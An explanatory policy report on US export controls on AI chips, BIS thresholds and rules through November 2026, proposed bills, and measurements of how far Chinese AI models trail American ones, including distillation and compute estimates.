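# Export controls, US–China competition in frontier AI, and other legal protection for American AI developers

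## What American AI developers want protected, and how rivals catch up

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to a foreign person, without a government licence. The United States uses export controls to keep its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and some of the equipment for making them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes their aim as keeping an American edge in the two countries' rivalry over AI.

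A Chinese company needs more than chips from the United States. It can also put questions to an American AI system over the internet and train its own system on the answers, which chip rules do not directly stop. Lawyers and legislators have therefore turned to trade secret law, sanctions and limits on the sale of Chinese systems. In July 2026, members of Congress also introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Collaboration Act), a bill that would let American developers cooperate on security without liability under antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrain competition. How well each of these tools works depends on what it is meant to protect and how a rival is trying to catch up.

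### Developers, models, weights and compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American ones are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), and Google DeepMind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The Chinese developers mentioned repeatedly are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, and the technology groups Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance.

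A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer has it imitate good solutions and rewards it for solving hard problems. Anyone who has the weights can run the finished model without repeating the training. Customers who query the model receive its answers but not its weights.

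Training and running AI models both take computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a single year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. A company with less compute has to run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users, unless it uses its compute more efficiently.

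Most American frontier developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Many Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. There are exceptions in both countries. Epoch AI's model data lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

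Chinese companies' motives for publishing their models' weights are harder to document than the practice itself, but competition at home may be one reason. The newsletter writer aiproem, in *Part II*, describes price competition that "races to zero" and large platforms that bundle and subsidise, so that distribution matters as much as the model. A company that earns little from selling access at home loses little revenue by publishing the weights, and it may gain users abroad. It also needs fewer chips of its own, because other people run the model on their computers.

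*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists several reasons for customers to choose open-weight models: they can host the model privately, send no data back to its maker, adapt it, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. CNAS notes that American cloud companies sell hosted versions of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Open weights can come with conditions. Kimi K3's licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, lets anyone use and modify the model but requires some businesses that resell access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The drawback, which AISI also stresses, is that developers cannot undo publication. They cannot monitor or ban users of a downloaded copy, and users can remove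 its safeguards.

### Four meanings of protection

"Protecting" an American developer can mean keeping its technical lead, the time it takes a Chinese model to match an American model's capabilities. Officials care about the lead for military reasons and because it gives people who guard computer networks a head start. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when these defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

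Protection can also mean protecting an investment from copying. A developer pays for research, data and failed experiments, and a copier pays for much less of that. The developer would have the same grievance if the copier were in California, or if the copy were too weak to threaten the American lead.

Protecting sales differs from preventing theft, because a rival can charge less without having copied anything. Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking by the evaluator Arena and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. American buyers of AI benefit from such prices, so a law that shields sales would hurt them in a way that a law against theft does not.

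Finally, a developer may want time to test a model and build safeguards without a competitor overtaking it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by supporters of the Collaboration Act, treats this as a collective-action problem in which each company shortens its testing for fear of falling behind. The competitor is often another American company, and export controls on China do not relieve the pressure from domestic rivals.

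A measure can serve one of these aims at the expense of another. In 2026 the US government, worried about what Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could do, placed export controls on them for 18 days. Restricting foreign access reduced the chances to misuse or copy the models, which helped protect the American lead, but it also left Anthropic with fewer foreign customers while Chinese developers were free to sell to them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has still accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to develop Kimi K3.

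### How a rival catches up

The most direct way to catch up is to get more chips. Chinese companies buy some lawfully, and smugglers bring in others. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a Los Angeles prosecution over at least 21 shipments that allegedly passed through Singapore and Malaysia.

A company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over a network, which is called remote access. The committee cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through an intermediary. No American rule restricted remote access when the committee wrote. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, BIS has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

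Rivals can try to catch up without American hardware by querying an American model and training their own on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, has legitimate uses, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It is unauthorised when it breaks the terms on which the source model's owner gave access. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation carries over a model's capabilities without its safeguards. It also bypasses the security that companies have built around their weights. Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once, but the thief would have to get past that security.

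Rivals also gain skills when engineers change employers or return to China. Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers, and Chinese developers invent techniques of their own. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive credits them with several that have become central to the design of American models, but also holds that Kimi K3 borrowed from American models.

| Route | Kind of law that addresses it |
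|---|---|
| Buying or smuggling chips | Export controls, with criminal penalties for smuggling |
| Remote access to chips abroad | Export controls, since November 2026 |
| Querying models | Terms of service; possibly trade secret law and sanctions; the Collaboration Act, if Congress passes it |
| Stealing weights | Trade secret law and laws against computer intrusion |
| Hiring | Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, but only for confidential information |
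| Reading published research | Almost none, though a patent may cover a particular technique |
| Independent invention | None directly; chip controls make experiments harder |

How much each route contributes is disputed. The House committee maintains that without Western equipment, chips, cloud services and stolen model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry", but nobody has the data to test the part about stolen capabilities. CNAS, which also wants tougher action, concedes that measuring the effect of distillation would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Tighter chip controls also make querying American models more attractive because, as CNAS points out, a developer that has an American model generate its training data saves its own scarce chips for other work.

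### How large the lead is

According to Meserole's testimony, as reported by Just Security, American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and distillation has helped cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. Just Security gives no test or list of models behind these numbers, and the Forum's members are among the companies that distillation hurts, so the figures are best taken as an informed industry judgement. The earlier lead looks high compared with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by more than 14.

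AISI's estimate uses a published method but covers a narrower subject. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then found the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. This puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 in the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the new one is based on only two models, so the gap has probably narrowed, but by an uncertain amount. AISI compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although both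 open models were Chinese.

A broader American test gave a longer lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026. It borrowed a technique from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

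p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to results in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds.

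In DeepSeek's own results, the same model performed about as well as American models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one published mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and good models all score near the top on easy tests.

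This is also why percentage gaps are a poor guide to gaps in time. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Depending on the test, a few points can represent weeks of work or most of a year.

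Kimi K3, which came out after the AISI and CAISI estimates, widened the disagreement. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the model had overturned the accepted view of a six-to-eight-month lag. General rankings gave his argument some support, since only the two newest American models placed above it. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. It got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes did not convert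 these results into an estimate of the lag in months.

Analysts can calculate different lags between American and Chinese models from the same scores. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear at intervals and seldom tie, so an analyst must choose whether to compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth trend line. Release dates also distort the lag. If an American company finishes a model and holds it back for testing, the lead between public models shrinks even though no Chinese developer has improved.

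The 2026 measurements suggest that Chinese models trail American ones by about four to eight months in general capability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. These measurements don't include how many copies of a model each country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the larger American advantage was in this capacity, because the United States had more chips in total.

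The lag could also grow again. Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a lag measured while everyone is racing may be a poor guide to what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. If the derived part is large, Chinese progress should slow along with American progress. If it is small, each month of an American pause would shrink the lead by a month.

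## How US export controls on AI chips work

The Commerce Department's current powers over exports come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The act lets the department keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and forbid unlicensed transfers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that the act also exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take public comments first. BIS can therefore change overnight what Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, may sell in China, and it has done so several times since 2022.

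### From a chip to a licence

An exporter first has to work out whether the American regulations apply to the item. The regulations cover goods located in the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad.

The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each kind of product has a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them have 4A090. A chip that is too slow to fall under 3A090 can usually go to an ordinary commercial customer without a licence.

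Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends on its destination. China belongs to a set of countries under American arms embargoes, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in the group or to Macau, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

Exporters also need a licence to deliver chips elsewhere if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in one of these places. BIS confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but the requirement dates from 17 November 2023. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, counts as Chinese for this purpose.

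Some controls depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. These generally apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which the regulations define to include awareness that such a use is highly probable. So an exporter who sees warning signs and decides not to ask questions may still break the law.

BIS decides on licence applications together with other government departments. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they assess each sale without a presumption either way, but they can still refuse. The standard also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

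### Chips made abroad and knowledge shared at home

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A law that covered only shipments from American ports would not apply to chips sent directly from Taiwan to China.

BIS reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under American regulations if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment comes directly from such technology or software. Makers of advanced chips depend on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips, including those that no American company designed. Morrison Foerster notes that the version for advanced computing chips applies to shipments to any destination.

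The regulations also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Lawyers call this the *de minimis* rule because it exempts products with less American content. BIS has removed this exemption for some sensitive goods.

BIS has used this reach to control more than processors. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more. These entries cover chipmaking equipment, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. A machine built in Europe or Asia may therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States, and allied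 governments resent this.

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip's design files or the settings of a manufacturing process. The rule does not cover published research or releases to American citizens, permanent residents or refugees. For example, a chip-equipment company might need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer on a work visa join a project.

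BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirements it created for advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. They matter more under older controls on chipmaking technology, and they do little to restrict the ordinary movement of AI researchers between companies.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

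The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. AI chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and the formula corrects for this. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 36,000. When the results differ, the highest one counts. Exporters have to use the speed for ordinary calculations, which is half the speed Nvidia often advertises for data containing many zeros.

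With Nvidia's published specifications, the formula gives these results:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, the B200's is more than seven times, and the H20's is about half.

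Chips with a lower TPP can also be controlled, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density in October 2023 to stop companies from avoiding the rule by dividing one powerful processor into several small ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 is controlled if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the first threshold, and its density is about 0.3 below the second. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after BIS announced these limits.

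The H20 exposed a weakness in the formula. TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, which is the main bottleneck in training a model. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, often matters more. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but five-sixths of its memory bandwidth, which makes it good for serving users even though it is a poor chip for training.

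The licensing rule of January 2026 therefore allows case-by-case review of exports to China only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of roughly 20,900 by its published specifications, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above chips already on sale.

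### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They initially covered a chip only if it both reached the 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its controlled chips but had slower connections. Chinese developers could legally buy them for about a year.

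In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the connection test and adding the density test. It also widened the controls on chipmaking machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS extended the licence requirement for these machines beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under arms embargoes.

The Biden administration's last major step, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. Published on 15 January, it would have required authorisation for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also put controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. Its supporters wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. Chip companies and several friendly governments objected that it rationed sales to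 countries that had done nothing wrong. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, even though the chip's TPP was below the published thresholds. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, without amending the regulations. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging domestic companies from buying the chip.

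President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 as well, in return for a 25% share for the government. The January 2026 rule put the policy into the regulations and attached conditions that protect American buyers of chips:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity needed for one.
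- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its total shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips in the United States before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments that start in a third country and for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A company in Shenzhen could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s at home than at its data centre in Malaysia. The arrangement lets American officials check every lawful shipment as it passes through the United States.

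The policy has so far produced few sales. Nvidia received H200 licences in May 2026, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule also cast doubt on the license requirement for companies headquartered in China, though the problem took a year to surface. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the diffusion rule had moved that requirement from one part of the regulations to another, so when the government said it would not enforce the rule, some companies could argue that the requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, describes the concern that Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries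 such as Malaysia.

BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026, in which it maintained that the requirement had applied all along. Until further notice, it allowed data centres to keep using and servicing chips that they might have received without a proper licence.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

All these rules dealt with who receives a chip, but a Chinese company that rents computing power does not receive any chips. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy American chips and rent them to a company that was not allowed to buy them.

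BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country in the D:5 group. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule does not treat renting computing power as an export in general.

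A data centre's owner or operator must also apply for a licence if the centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts to serve Chinese companies on this scale. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The *de minimis* allowance does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

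"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. At the values in the table above, this is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia would total about 47 times the threshold even if each were only as fast as an H200.

Smaller projects can still stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200. A cluster just below the threshold could do that much computing in about five months. Training a frontier model in late 2026 takes far more computing.

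An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work as a single system. Unconnected sites may each stay below the threshold, but they would be of little help in training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. They could suit a company that only wants to answer users' questions, since different sites can handle different users. The rule is therefore likely to limit training more than everyday use.

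BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it saw no comparable security threat in them. Companies such as ByteDance run large ones. The chips that run them can usually train language models too, so the exemption depends on data centre operators knowing what their customers are running.

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to forbidden buyers higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian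 competitor can, but the remote access control still applies if it rents those chips to Chinese customers.

The rule also tightens a check on chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip. BIS left fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country to which exports need a licence. Without this presumption, a Chinese designer could order AI chips from a foreign factory and describe them as something else.

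BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of US export controls with import restrictions, stricter licensing and penalties for their companies, including addition to the Entity List.

BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule became binding. They are likely to contest both the new threshold and BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable", and operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014 in their defence.

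### Three measures in the defence bill

BIS could loosen any of these rules as quickly as it made them. Members of both parties in Congress want to put some of the restrictions into a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. They have attached three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

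None of the three measures was law on 9 December 2026. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the text negotiated between the two chambers. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The published summaries date from July and September, so negotiators may have changed details since.

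The AI Overwatch Act would forbid exports of the most advanced chips, at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier version set the period at two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the bill.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the act's conditions for exporting less advanced chips. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January 2026 rule. The act would also require individual licences and forbid blanket approvals.

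The ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for Blackwell chips. Its main effect would be to stop the President from offering Blackwell sales to China in trade talks during the 18 months. The administration has used sales of less powerful chips in this way. H200 sales could continue, with more paperwork and more scrutiny from Congress.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would require advanced chips to have some way of checking their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. One method researchers have proposed is to send a chip a coded message from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This check can't give an exact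 location, but it could show that a chip sold to Singapore is no longer near there.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to none in March. Roll Call reports that industry groups urged Congress in September to leave it out of the defence bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, argued that foreign customers would distrust American products if they believed Washington controlled them. That worry about sales is reasonable, but smuggled chips are difficult to find through paperwork alone. Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign against the bills.

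The MATCH Act is a bill to control exports of the machines that make chips. China needs foreign equipment to produce advanced chips in large numbers, and some of the most important suppliers are not American. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sells deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Commerce and State Departments would first work with allied governments to stop such equipment from reaching chipmakers in adversarial nations. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own licence requirements to that country's companies.

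The case for the bill is that an American ban achieves little, and loses American suppliers the sale, if a Chinese factory can buy an equivalent machine elsewhere. The Dutch government objects on ASML's behalf, and American industry groups warn that the bill would harm the diplomacy that joint controls depend on. Washington may well be able to carry out the bill's threat, since foreign machines often contain American technology. Allies could respond by removing that technology from their products, which would weaken the foreign direct product rule over time.

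## Do chip controls keep Chinese developers behind?

Congress would have reason to tighten export controls on chips only if the controls work. The case for them rests on four premises:

1. The most capable models depend on large amounts of compute.
2. China cannot get enough compute in other ways.
3. The time that the controls gain is worth having.
4. The gain exceeds the cost to American companies and the help that Chinese chipmakers get from losing their foreign competition.

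There is good evidence that China is short of compute. It is harder to establish how that shortage affects Chinese models, or whether selling China more chips would better serve American interests.

### How much capability depends on compute

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 and written by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each. These include some models that advanced the frontier. The figure surprised many people who had assumed that frontier models need enormous training runs.

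Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about five weeks on 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. This assumes that the run achieves 40% of the chip's theoretical speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that it needs about 70 million chip-hours. Huawei has a data centre in Inner Mongolia with roughly as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, although its chips would probably run less efficiently. So the controls cannot stop China from training a single model of this size, but they can stop a company from doing it on a small rented cluster. The same run would take more than ten years on a cluster just below the threshold in the November 2026 remote access rule.

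The disclosure leaves some room for larger runs. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" models could exclude the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A Chinese developer with less efficient methods would need more compute for the same result.

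Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Most of that improvement must have come from later training. Later training needs chips too, because the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

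Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The operations in a finished model's training leave out the experiments that taught the developer how to train it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and a tenth of the research compute, a developer would make progress about 35% as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are assumed rather than measured, but they reflect the idea that researchers with few chips cannot find out which of their ideas work.

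Some ideas take little compute to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, but the compute needed for the most demanding techniques had been doubling every year. A shortage of chips therefore slows a developer's research without stopping it, and the developer can also adopt techniques that others publish.

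The size of the resulting lag depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and that a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute. If the follower has access to the same methods, it reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln k / ln g years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an older estimate of g, about 3, with its own estimate of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, these values give very different lags:

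| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The faster rates of algorithmic progress imply a lag closer to the four to eight months by which Chinese models actually trail. These rates may overstate what better algorithms achieve on their own, since some models that look very efficient may have been trained on a stronger model's answers. But they make it plausible that a tenfold disadvantage in compute sets a Chinese developer back by less than a year.

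The first premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters often claim. A shortage of compute slows a company down but does not stop it from reproducing what others have done some months later.

### China's own chips

To compare the two countries' computing power, analysts convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese hardware.

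In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) assessed Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building, because the heat a building can shed limits the electricity its computers can use. One group of buildings had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips. At the other buildings, they looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They then worked out which Huawei chips would have been available when each building opened.

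Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips in operation. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger, and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

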